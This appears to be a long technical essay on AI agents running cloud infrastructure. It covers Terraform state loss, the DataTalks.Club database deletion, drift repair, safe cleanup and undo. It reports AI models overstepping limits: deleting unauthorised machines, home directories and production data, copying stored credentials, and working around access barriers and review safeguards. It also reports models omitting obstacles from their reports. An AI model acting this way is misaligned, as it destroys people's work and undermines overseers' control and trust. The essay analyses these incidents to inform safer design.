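Terraform manages cloud resources from written descriptions, but it acts only when someone runs it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three representations of a system. The configuration is a set of files describing the resources engineers want. The state file records which real resources Terraform manages, with their identifiers and settings. The third representation is the cloud itself, which has no central list of resources, so each one has to be queried separately.

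`terraform plan` compares these and prints the actions needed to make the cloud match the configuration. `terraform apply` carries them out. Terraform doesn't search the account for resources that match the configuration, so it plans as if a server missing from the state file doesn't exist.

The table shows what this means for a small project with a network, a server and a disk when its state file goes missing.

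| Situation | State file lists | Cloud contains | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | net-1, srv-1, disk-1 | net-1, srv-1, disk-1 | No changes |
| State file missing | Nothing | net-1, srv-1, disk-1 | Add 3 |
| After `apply` | net-2, srv-2, disk-2 | All six | No changes |

The last row is the treacherous one. The plan reports no changes, which normally means that all is well, but the account now has two of everything and Terraform no longer manages the originals. An idempotency key works only while the service remembers it, and `terraform apply` is safe to repeat only while the state file survives. (Some resources must have unique names. The cloud provider refuses to create a second one, so `apply` stops partway with an error and leaves an incomplete set of duplicates.)

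An agent that notices the three proposed additions in time should apply nothing and look for the missing state file, for instance in shared storage or on a colleague's computer. If the file is gone for good, the agent can rebuild it by import, which links a block of the configuration to a resource that already exists:

1. Find the identifiers of the existing network, server and disk.
2. Write an import instruction for each, such as "the server called `web` in the configuration is srv-1".
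3. Run `terraform plan` again. It should now propose three imports and no additions, changes or deletions.
4. Apply the plan only if that is all it contains.

Yang, Guan and colleagues use the same criterion in their experiments, counting a repair as correct only if the plan contains nothing but the required imports. The second step is easy to get wrong. In one of their tests, an agent wrote a resource's name and identifier in reverse order and couldn't work out the correct format.

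If `apply` has already created duplicates, the new state file lists exactly which resources to remove, so it has to stay separate from the old one until those resources are gone.

### The DataTalks.Club incident

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 he wanted to move the website of another project to AWS with the help of Claude Code. He added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives the following sequence:

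1. At about 10 pm on February 26, Grigorev let Claude Code run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one.
2. Grigorev saw a long list of resources being created, although they already existed. He canceled the command, but it had already created some of them.
3. He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new resources and delete only those.
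4. During this cleanup, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer. Thinking that the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent was still deleting resources. It announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and this would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, who didn't stop it.
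7. At about 11 pm, the command deleted everything in the state file, which now described the live course platform. The database, the network and the load balancers disappeared, along with the automatic database snapshots.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the archive arrived after the agent had finished deleting. He also says the plan contained about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. By his account, Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started applying the plan before he had taken in the number.

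Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop that gave the automation wrong information about what existed. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. The argument for `terraform destroy` at step 6 would have been sound if the state file from step 2 had still been there, since it listed only what Terraform had just created. But the previously missing state file had replaced it, so the command deleted the database. Both Grigorev and the agent were relying on a stale read of the folder.

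Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and asks for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. Seeing the production database at the top of that list would probably have stopped him.

AWS still had a snapshot that customers couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so every computer uses the same one, and turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. Claude Code may now write a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands.

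Shared storage for the state file would have prevented the first mistake, and deletion protection would have prevented the worst one. Personal review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, read the agent's announcement about `terraform destroy` and found it reasonable.

### When two programs undo each other's work

Reconciliation loops can undo each other's changes for ever, like two Wikipedia bots where one changes "color" to "colour" and the other changes it back. *Dynamic Consistency Analysis for Convergent Operators* (Couch and Chiarini, 2008) explains such conflicts using fixed points, the states that a program leaves unchanged. Programs are consistent if they share at least one fixed point.

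Suppose a configuration sets a website to 3 replicas, while an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number to the traffic, currently sets it to 8. The two have no fixed point in common, so the number will alternate between 3 and 8 for as long as both are applied. If an engineer deletes the replicas line from the configuration, any number satisfies it, and the website can stay at 8.

There may be nobody who knows every program at work in a large system, so Couch and Chiarini propose a test for contradictions between programs that doesn't require reading their rules. Some programs have to wait for others. For example, a web service can't start until another program has connected the disk that holds its files. Suppose n programs run in a fixed order and the longest chain of such dependencies has k links. If each program does nothing until its conditions are met and then needs only one step,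 k rounds, or n × k runs, are enough for everything to settle. If the system is still changing after k rounds and nobody else has interfered, the programs contradict each other.

### How field ownership exposes the conflict

Kubernetes can catch such a contradiction at the first overwrite. Each object has many fields, such as its image and its number of replicas. With a method called server-side apply, every program gives its name when it writes, and the server records which program manages which field. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* uses the autoscaler as an example. In outline, it goes like this:

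1. An engineer applies a configuration with `replicas: 3`. The server records the engineer's tool as the manager of that field.
2. Traffic rises, and the autoscaler changes the number to 8. It now manages the field.
3. The engineer applies the same configuration again, perhaps to update the image. The server rejects the request because of a conflict with the autoscaler over `replicas`.
4. The engineer can force the change and take the field back, delete the line from the configuration and leave the field to the autoscaler, or change the line to 8 and share the field.

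Deleting the line is the right choice here, but only after the conflict has appeared. If the engineer deletes it before the autoscaler has written to the field, nothing manages the field and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one replica. On a busy website, that could cause an outage.

A version check would miss this problem if the engineer had read the object just before writing, because the engineer's copy would be current and the check would accept the 3. Field ownership works regardless of when anyone last read the object. It also lets several programs change different parts of one object without interfering with each other. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, demonstrates this with a second program that adds its own note to an object Strimzi manages.

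An agent can easily make changes without this protection, because only server-side apply produces conflicts. An ordinary update to the same field always goes through, as the autoscaler's did in step 2.

The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, identifies itself to the server as `kubectl` unless the user chooses another name. If two agents both use `kubectl apply --server-side` with the default name, the server treats them as one manager and reports no conflict. The server also removes any field that a manager applied last time but omits this time, unless another manager also manages it. So if agent A adds a memory limit and agent B then applies a configuration without one, the server deletes the limit. Each agent should therefore have its own name, which can be set with one command-line option.

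Forced writes are the other weak point. A guest post on the Kubernetes blog (2022) criticizes `kubectl` for offering only two options when there is a conflict: fail or force everything. An agent that adds `--force-conflicts` to correct one field also takes over every other disputed field in the request.

Controllers routinely force their writes through conflicts. Kubernetes recommends that they always do so on objects they own, since a simple program may not be able to resolve a conflict. According to Strimzi's announcement, reposted by API Evangelist, its controller first tries to write without force. If there is a conflict, the controller logs it and then overwrites the other change. A better rule for an agent is to stop at the conflict and find out who manages the field, since it can ask, unlike a simple controller.

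### Reverting an emergency fix

Suppose a shop's database starts refusing connections at night because it has reached its limit of 100. The engineer on call raises the limit to 400 in the AWS console. In the morning, an agent that doesn't know about this change is asked to add a cost label to the same database. It edits the Terraform configuration and runs a plan, which would add the label but also lower the connection limit back to 100. If the agent applies the plan, the database will refuse connections again once it reaches that limit.

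Interviews by Yang, Guan and colleagues at a large cloud provider suggest that such drift is normal. Engineers bypass Terraform to fix urgent problems, test performance settings and turn on extra logging while debugging. Often nobody copies the change back into the configuration, and the next plan doesn't show who made it or why.

Before applying a plan, an agent should compare it with the task. If the task is to add one label, the agent should ask about any other change in the plan before applying anything. It should check separately for resources that somebody created by hand, because they aren't in the state file and don't appear in the plan.

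### Can agents repair drift?

If the emergency fix was right, somebody has to update the configuration to match it. Yang, Guan and colleagues built NSync to do this. It starts from the cloud provider's request log, which records every change regardless of which tool made it. NSync discards requests that only read something, cancels out resources that were created and then deleted, and has a language model edit the configuration to include the remaining changes. The model also receives a report listing which resources still differ from the configuration and where the configuration describes them.

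They tested it on 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects, the largest with 1,930 resources. They compared it with an ordinary agent that had a shell and editing tools. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Correct at first attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The ordinary agent's most worrying mistake was to conclude that it should apply the existing configuration, which would have removed the difference by undoing the colleague's change. Yang, Guan and colleagues blame the output of `terraform plan`, which presents the configuration as correct and makes the relevant lines hard to find among many others. On one project, removing the special report from NSync lowered its three-attempt score from 98% to 60%, about the same as the ordinary agent's 57%. The wording of a tool's output can therefore determine whether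 an agent keeps a colleague's fix.

The three-attempt scores overstate how well both systems would do in practice, because somebody has to recognize which attempt is correct. If the ordinary agent's attempts had been independent, at least one of three would have succeeded in 1 − 0.51³, or 87% of cases. The actual figure was 71%, so the agent tended to fail repeatedly on the same cases, and retrying is a poor substitute for better information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also far behind current models, which probably make fewer of these mistakes.

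NSync treats every change as one to keep, so it would add a forgotten debugging server to the configuration along with the emergency fix. Yang, Guan and colleagues leave the problem of separating temporary changes from lasting ones to future work. The request log alone isn't enough to solve it, because it shows what somebody did but not whether they meant it to last.

An agent also has to know whether the drift is real. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitoring tool silently returns nothing, as it might after a timeout. With the model gpt-oss:120b, one such fault lowered an ordinary agent's success at locating problems from 22% to 11%, and at detecting them from 50% to 40%. Their system, RIVA, checks each setting in two different ways before accepting a conclusion about it, for example by reading a log through the usual tool and then directly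 on the machine.

RIVA raised average success from 28% to 44% when all the tools worked, and from 27% to 50% when one was faulty. A faulty tool shouldn't improve its performance, so the gap between 44% and 50% gives an idea of how noisy these results are. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to splitting the job between two agents, one that runs the checks and one that interprets them.

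Still, the underlying problem is serious for any loop, because an empty result can mean either that nothing exists or that the query failed. A loop that confuses the two will create everything again, as Terraform did at DataTalks.Club when it found no state file.

### Putting a language model in the loop

The loop stops acting when the actual state matches the desired state. With an ordinary program, the desired state stays the same until somebody edits it. Suppose a team instead gives an agent the instruction "make sure we have a suitable server for the wiki" and runs it every night. On Monday the model writes a configuration with one medium-sized server. On Tuesday it starts over and writes one with two small servers. Both are sensible, but the second plan deletes Monday's server. If the model chose at random among four equally good designs, it would replace the previous night's design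 75% of the time, for as long as the team kept running it.

Renaming a resource can be enough to make Terraform replace it. Terraform identifies a resource by its name in the configuration, so if an agent calls the server `wiki` on Monday and `wiki_server` on Tuesday, the plan deletes the server and creates an identical one. Anything stored only on the old server is lost. Terraform's `moved` block specifies that two names refer to the same resource. Yang, Guan and colleagues had to add these blocks when they graded agents that had picked a different name.

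Research on infrastructure code confirms that one request has many acceptable answers. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) had to correct an existing benchmark to accept legitimate variations. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs each request five times and measures whether the results are valid and secure, what they cost, and whether at least one of the five succeeds. A model could score perfectly on all of these measures and still write five different systems. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) is closer to everyday work because its 100 tasks involve changing existing projects, with tests that check the result.

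The remedy is to keep the model out of the repeated comparison. The model edits the configuration once for each new request, starting from the existing version. The team saves the result in its repository, and an ordinary program compares it with the cloud every night. The two-run test for document edits also works here. After the first change is in place, the same instruction in a new session should produce an empty plan.

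### Proposing a state or acting directly

An agent that edits a configuration proposes a desired state, while one that runs AWS commands changes resources directly. Proposing has clear advantages in a shared workspace, because colleagues can read the change before it takes effect and a version check can catch simultaneous edits to the file. If the agent crashes after making the edit, the reconciliation loop still applies it. Retries are also much safer because setting a desired state is idempotent.

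But some necessary actions aren't states to maintain. Restarting a stuck program or restoring a backup is done at a particular moment, so it makes no sense to keep enforcing it. Emergencies are also why engineers bypass Terraform, and an agent on night duty would face the same pressure.

*ARBITER* (2026), a system for repairing services on Kubernetes, offers a compromise for these cases. Its planner, either a language model or an ordinary program, can choose only from a fixed list of action types. Separate software checks the choice, records the previous state where needed and changes only the named target. If a specified warning sign appears within a set time, the software reverses the change. This limits the damage from a bad decision, but someone must predict which actions an emergency will require.

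| Arrangement | What happens if the agent repeats itself | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs commands directly | Depends on each command | Experiments in an account with nothing valuable in it |
| The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions | The software can refuse or reverse the repeat | Restarts and urgent repairs |
| The agent edits the desired state | Usually nothing | Lasting changes to shared systems |

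A loop also enforces a wrong desired state as persistently as a correct one. If an agent deletes a colleague's server from the configuration, the next `apply` deletes the real server. If the colleague recreates it under Terraform's management but nobody corrects the file, the following `apply` deletes it again. A person should therefore separately approve any deletions in a plan, and databases should have deletion protection that the agent has no permission to turn off.

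## How can an agent clean up or undo its work without harming others?

Requiring approval for every deletion makes sense for a database but would be tedious for scratch files. In one session, a coding agent may write test scripts, create branches and extra working directories, start a local web server and add fake customers to a test database. When it finishes, it should remove only its own leftovers. This can be difficult because the agent may have lost the record of what it created, and a colleague's work can look just like a leftover.

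### What agents leave behind

Most clutter does little harm at first. An unused branch makes a list longer, and a fake customer record distorts a sales report. Idle cloud resources also cost money, and the cost grows as they accumulate. Suppose a company's agents forget two test servers a week, each costing $0.10 an hour. After a year, 104 servers are running, and the company has spent about $46,000 on them. If a program deletes every test server after a week, only about two forgotten servers are running at any time, and the yearly cost falls to about $1,750.

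Credentials and automated helpers that an agent leaves behind can be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a job couldn't read its cloud files, so GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied a file of access tokens to the machine running the job. Those copies stay usable until somebody deletes them or the tokens expire. In a later simulation by OpenAI, a user asked GPT-6 Astra for an hourly helper that would repair failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. If everyone forgets about such a helper when the project ends, it keeps running with all those permissions.

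### When deleting is worth the risk

Leaving clutter usually does a small harm, while deleting something that a colleague needs can do a large one. Let p be the probability that somebody needs the thing, L the loss if the agent wrongly deletes it, and c the cost of keeping it if nobody does. Deleting then costs pL on average and keeping costs (1 − p)c, so deleting is better only if

p < c / (c + L)

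Suppose an unlabeled disk costs $5 a month and might hold $5,000 worth of work. If the agent can only keep or delete the disk, it should delete it only if the chance that somebody needs it is below 0.1%. If the agent can also ask a colleague, which takes a minute and costs $1, asking is the cheapest choice whenever that chance is between 0.02% and 80%, provided the colleague knows the answer.

If the agent first copies the disk to cheap storage, a mistaken deletion may cost only the $50 it takes to restore the disk. Deleting is then cheaper than asking as long as the chance of a mistake is below 2%. But the backup has to be stored where the deletion won't remove it too. At DataTalks.Club, the automatic snapshots disappeared together with the database.

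The risk of deleting something that somebody needs rises quickly with the number of files deleted. If an agent is 99.9% sure that each of 200 files is safe to delete, and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of deleting at least one that somebody needs.

### How to make ownership checkable

An agent can avoid most of this guessing if it leaves evidence of ownership when it creates something. For a test server, the procedure could look like this:

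1. The harness generates an identifier for the session, such as `run-8f3c`, and stores it outside the model's context.
2. The agent creates the server with that identifier as a label, along with an expiry time.
3. The service returns the server's permanent identifier, and the harness adds it to a creation record.
4. At the end, the harness lists everything with the label and compares the list with the record.
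5. It deletes what appears in both, unless somebody has changed it or started using it, and reports the rest.

The label has to be part of the request that creates the server. If the agent plans to add it afterwards but crashes first, the server has neither a label nor an entry in the record. With the label in the request, the harness can still find the server if the agent crashes before the third step.

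A server that has the agent's label but is missing from the agent's record may belong to somebody else. For example, a colleague may have copied the agent's server, labels included, for a demonstration. The agent can usually find out by checking the cloud provider's request log, which shows who created each server.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A matching name | Somebody chose a similar name | Other people use the same naming scheme |
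| A label | Which session a resource was created for | People copy labels along with resources |
| A recorded identifier | The agent created this particular thing | Somebody else may have started using it |
| An expiry time | How long the creator expected to need it | The work may have taken longer |
| An owner reference | Which other object it belongs to | Somebody may need it after its owner is gone |

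The recorded identifier also has to be one that the system never reuses. Operating systems number running programs and reuse the numbers. If an agent's test server crashes and its number, 4821, later goes to a colleague's program, an agent that stops process 4821 stops the colleague's program. Recording the start time as well prevents this.

Expiry times work even if the agent never returns, because an ordinary program can delete whatever has expired. Anyone who still needs the resource must be able to extend its expiry time, and a warning a day before deletion gives them the chance. A short expiry time suits a test server that the agent can recreate in minutes, but it would be reckless for a disk that holds the only copy of somebody's results.

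In Kubernetes, an object can have an owner reference that names another object as its owner, and by default Kubernetes deletes the dependents once the owner is gone. An agent can create one object for its session, make it the owner of everything else it creates, and delete only that object at the end. A temporary directory or a disposable container serves the same purpose for files and processes. Keeping all temporary work in one such place is simpler than tracking hundreds of items, as long as nobody else puts anything there.

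Other people may start using something an agent created, so the agent can't assume it is still safe to delete. Suppose an agent creates a branch on Monday and a colleague adds two commits to it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the creation record is still correct, but deleting the branch would discard the colleague's work. Version checks also work for deletions. The agent deletes the branch only if it still ends at the commit the agent made. This check doesn't protect a colleague who uses a resource without changing it, for example by running a demonstration on a test server, so before deleting a server the agent also has to look at recent connections.

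### When a matching name leads to the wrong target

Names and patterns are easy to search for, so an agent may be tempted to treat them as evidence of who started a job. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to stop a test job called `eval-math-3`, and the agent stops every job whose name begins with `eval-`. The prefix shows what kind of job it is but not who started it, so if the whole team uses it, the command ends everyone's tests.

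OpenAI reports a case from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model targeted the wrong machines. A user had authorized it to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them in the namespace where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed Git worktrees, then acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. It stopped after the user objected.

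Several signs should have stopped the agent earlier. The missing machine might

have already been deleted, leaving nothing to do, or it might have been in another namespace. Neither possibility justified acting on machine 5 instead. The running processes suggested that somebody was using the machines. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, and forcing the removal bypasses that protection.

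After the model's release in July 2026, users reported worse accidents. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI explained a "handful" of such deletions by saying the model tried to redirect `$HOME`, a variable that contains the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the real home directory.

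This can happen in a few ordinary steps:

1. An agent creates `/tmp/test-home` and sets `$HOME` to that path, so that a program under test saves its settings there.
2. The program runs, and the tool call ends.
3. In the next tool call, the agent deletes `$HOME` to clean up. The harness has started a new shell, in which the variable again contains `/Users/anna`.

The agent acted on a stale read, with severe consequences. It remembered the variable's earlier value, but the shell used the current one. If the agent had recorded the path `/tmp/test-home` when it created the directory and deleted exactly that path, the changed variable wouldn't have mattered.

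Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't requested, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Such tests often empty tables before or after each run so that every test starts from the same state. This is good practice on a test database, but if the settings file contains the live database's address, the same command deletes real customer records. Even a setting called `TEST_DATABASE_URL` could contain that address. A safer test program looks inside the database for a marker that exists only in test copies, and deletes nothing unless it finds one.

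The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the deletions as an AI incident with realized harm. Its explanation is AI-generated from news coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm the users' accounts. OpenAI's admission that home directories disappeared is stronger evidence.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* observes that all the reported deletions happened in a mode that gives Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox. The default sandbox would have protected the home directory because it lets the agent write only inside the project, but it doesn't protect the project itself. In an April 2026 case from the same account, an agent decided that a rewrite from Python to Go was complete enough and deleted the user's entire project. (The account blames GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out months later, so the agent was probably running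 an earlier model.) A second model that reviews risky commands had approved the deletion. The reviewer could see what the command would delete, but it couldn't judge whether the old code was still needed without knowing whether the rewrite worked.

### What tests of destructive actions count

Published rates of destructive actions vary enormously, even for one model. The table converts OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol into failure rates.

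| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with planted user changes | Overwriting the user's changes or data | 17% | 12% for GPT-5.5 |
| Simulated workplace software | A destructive action, without instructions about confirmation | 2.9% | 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Any serious action that the user would probably not expect | 0.135% | 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra |

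The highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest. In the first test, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol: Terra failed 19% of the time and Luna 27%. The test mainly covers edits to existing work, so an agent can pass it and still delete the wrong server.

The workplace test is closer to the cleanup problem. OpenAI built it around ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The default instructions about confirmation eliminated Sol's destructive actions but didn't reduce its service disruptions, which can hurt colleagues even if no data disappears. Sol's disruption rate was 0.8% without the instructions and 1.0% with them, and Astra's rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, though these differences may be noise.

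For the third test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had both models regenerate the last turn of each conversation. A monitoring model flagged actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Such actions include deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive files to unapproved services. Sol received 73 flags, about one in 740 turns, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. A team whose agents take 100 comparable turns a day would see a flag about once a week with Sol and every 16 days with Astra.

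The 34 flags include actions other than deletions. None of the four examples OpenAI published for Astra involved deleting anything, and in one, the model weakened a safeguard that prevented unreviewed code from going live. *The Agentic Blast Radius* separately reports a destructive behavior rate of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These figures deserve caution because the paper's account of the April incident is confused, but OpenAI confirms that Sol took more of the serious actions than GPT-5.5.

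OpenAI attributes Sol's behavior partly to greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and found that prompts urging the model to persist could make the behavior worse. Persistence helps when fixing a bug, but during cleanup an obstacle often means that the thing belongs to someone else. An agent that lacks permission to delete a folder should usually conclude that the folder isn't its own. In another test, when agents met barriers such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tasks were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards.

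The improvement from Sol to Astra appears real, but its size is uncertain. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and such awareness may make a model behave more carefully. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Later models seem to have kept most of this improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters for cleanup because if an agent fails to delete a server and doesn't report the failure, nobody knows the server is still running.

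Anthropic tests its models for destructive actions by putting them in simulated systems and by having them continue from earlier Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, calls the model the company's best-aligned so far but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version before its staff could use it widely, partly to check whether it would damage internal systems. Such a review is worthwhile but can easily miss rare mistakes. If a mistake happens once in 1,000 sessions, 500 test sessions have a 61% chance of missing it.

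In OpenAI's computer-use benchmark, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol and about 75% below that of Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Fable 5.1's rate was less than half of Sol's. The benchmark counts deleted data together with exposed secrets and dashboards shared too widely, so it doesn't show which model cleans up most safely.

### Sagas and compensating actions

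If an agent fails halfway through a task, it may have to undo finished steps as well as remove leftovers. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced a method for this in 1987, called a saga. They wanted to avoid long database transactions that keep everyone else waiting, so a saga divides the work into short steps that take effect immediately. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ that cancels it. The saga then ends in one of two ways:

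- All steps succeed: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.
- A step fails after j steps have succeeded, and the system compensates for them in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Suppose an agent is preparing for a new employee. It creates an account, buys a software license and tries to reserve a laptop, but none is available. The saga cancels the license and then deletes the account. The reverse order matters because the license may be attached to the account.

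Other people can see the steps before the saga finishes. A colleague may already have added the new account to a project, and deleting it then would leave a broken reference. A compensating action also doesn't erase what happened, so LIMBO counts a duplicate charge even after a refund.

Compensating actions can fail too, so the system has to be able to repeat them. This makes it hard to choose how to undo a change. Suppose a shared budget is $100, an agent adds $20, and a colleague then adds $30, bringing it to $150. If the agent undoes its change by restoring the old value, the budget returns to $100 and the colleague's $30 is lost. If the agent subtracts its own $20 instead, the budget is correctly $130, but repeating the subtraction after a lost reply makes it $110.

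Subtracting from the budget needs an idempotency key. Restoring the old value needs a version check, so that the agent puts it back only if nobody has changed the budget since, and asks a person otherwise.

### Preparing the inverse before acting

Some actions destroy the information needed to undo them. After an agent deletes a database, it can't work out from the empty space what the tables contained. In CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues therefore build every tool that changes something in three parts:

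1. `prepare` saves whatever the undo will need. Before a database deletion, it copies the structure and all the rows to a temporary directory.
2. `exec` carries out the action.
3. `reverse` restores the earlier state from the saved information, and CoAgent can run it without consulting the model.

This is more reliable than asking a model to invent an undo after something has gone wrong, when the agent may no longer have the old values in its context. It was also feasible for a realistic set of actions. During the 71 cluster tasks described earlier, CoAgent's tool-building agent created 12 tools that changed the cluster, and all 12 had a working inverse. Half of the final 25 tools existed after the first 13 tasks, so later tasks could mostly reuse existing tools.

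Restoring the data doesn't undo the effects of its absence, such as the errors customers saw while a website's database was missing. Saving a copy also takes time and storage, which could be considerable for a large database. CoAgent deletes the saved information once the agent's session commits, so a colleague who discovers the mistake the following week can't use it.

CoAgent solves the budget problem by reordering writes, but only for changes its own agents make through it. If a colleague edits the budget on a website in the meantime, restoring a saved value can still overwrite that edit.

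Other systems also support undo. GoEX, an early runtime for language models, argued for undo so that a person could check an action after it had run instead of approving it beforehand. SagaLLM applies sagas to planning tasks whose steps run one after another, but Lyu and colleagues object that it can't guarantee a correct order when several agents work at once. Atomix wraps individual tool calls in transactions and tracks progress to decide when their effects can become final. According to Lyu and colleagues, it doesn't cover outdated information in an agent's context.

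These criticisms come from the developers of a competing system, but they identify a real difference in purpose. A saga is enough if one agent has to back out of a failed task. If two agents may have acted on each other's unfinished work, undoing one agent's steps doesn't correct what the other concluded from them. CoAgent's notifications address that problem, but they require every agent to use CoAgent's tools.

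### Actions that have no undo

An agent cannot undo an email once someone has read it. It can send a correction, but the recipient may already have canceled a meeting or forwarded the message to a customer. Lyu and colleagues mark external emails and payments as unrecoverable, and CoAgent does not carry them out until every agent earlier in the order has committed. This keeps an agent from sending an email based on information that another agent is about to change, but the information can still be wrong for other reasons.

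A single agent can reduce the risk by leaving actions it can't undo until last. Suppose a task consists of sending a welcome email and three steps that the agent can undo, each with an independent 5% chance of failing. If the agent sends the email first, there is a 14% chance that a later step fails and it has to send an awkward correction. If it sends the email last, a failure in any other step stops the task before the email goes out. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes also helps, because the agent can cancel a queued message without affecting the recipient.

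A change can also gradually become unsafe to undo as other people build on it. Suppose an agent changes a shop's price function on Monday to return cents instead of dollars. On Tuesday, a colleague writes an invoice program that divides the result by 100. On Wednesday, the agent learns that its change broke an older report, so it reverts the change. Git restores the old function without a conflict because nobody else has edited that file, but the new invoices show a $50 item as 50 cents.

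A version check on the price function would have passed, since the colleague's work is in another file. Before reverting, the agent has to search for code that uses the function, including code written since Monday. Here it would do better to leave the function alone and repair the old report. In other cases it could restore the old function, add a second one that returns cents, and ask the colleague to switch. Either repair is a new change to the project, so the agent has to read the current code before writing and run the tests again afterward.

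## What rules have been written for agents, and do written rules suffice?

Git lets an agent revert a price function without checking whether a colleague has written a new invoice program that uses it. Somebody has to ask for such checks or build them into the model or the software around it. Researchers were trying to express this kind of care as a formula years before language models could edit a repository.

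### Side effects as a penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase stands in the quickest path, the robot knocks it over, because its goal doesn't include keeping the vase intact. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so the paper discusses a general penalty for changing the environment. But a penalty that counts every difference from the starting state also gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a shared repository, an agent with this penalty could improve its score by reverting a colleague's commit.

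Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) avoided this by comparing the current state with a baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty, relative reachability, measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(a, s) equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from a to s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can't get to s at all, R is zero.

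Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is large. A duplicate file adds almost no penalty because the agent can delete it in one step. With γ = 1 the penalty is zero, and with γ = 0.99 the reachability of states without the file falls by 1%. The file that the user asked for gets the same penalty, so the formula doesn't distinguish it from the duplicate. A second email to a customer does add a noticeable penalty because the agent can't unsend it, but the first email adds one for the same reason.

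Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of extra goals unrelated to its task. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty for the action grows with the differences between these estimates. It applies to gains as well as losses, because an agent that suddenly becomes able to do much more has gained power.

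Suppose one extra goal is to change how a shop rounds prices, and its value starts at 1 and falls by 1% for each edit required. With one rounding function, the goal is worth 0.99. If the agent writes a second one, the goal's value drops to 0.98, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for the redundant function. The penalty applies only if somebody included that goal in the set. Merging two rounding functions into one would also incur a penalty of 0.01, so the formula discourages removing duplication as much as adding it.

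Both groups tested their formulas in small grid worlds, but a company's cloud account has too many states to list. The formulas also measure what the agent can still do, while a redundant function mainly harms a colleague who doesn't know it exists. Being able to delete the function quickly doesn't help that colleague unless the agent does it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

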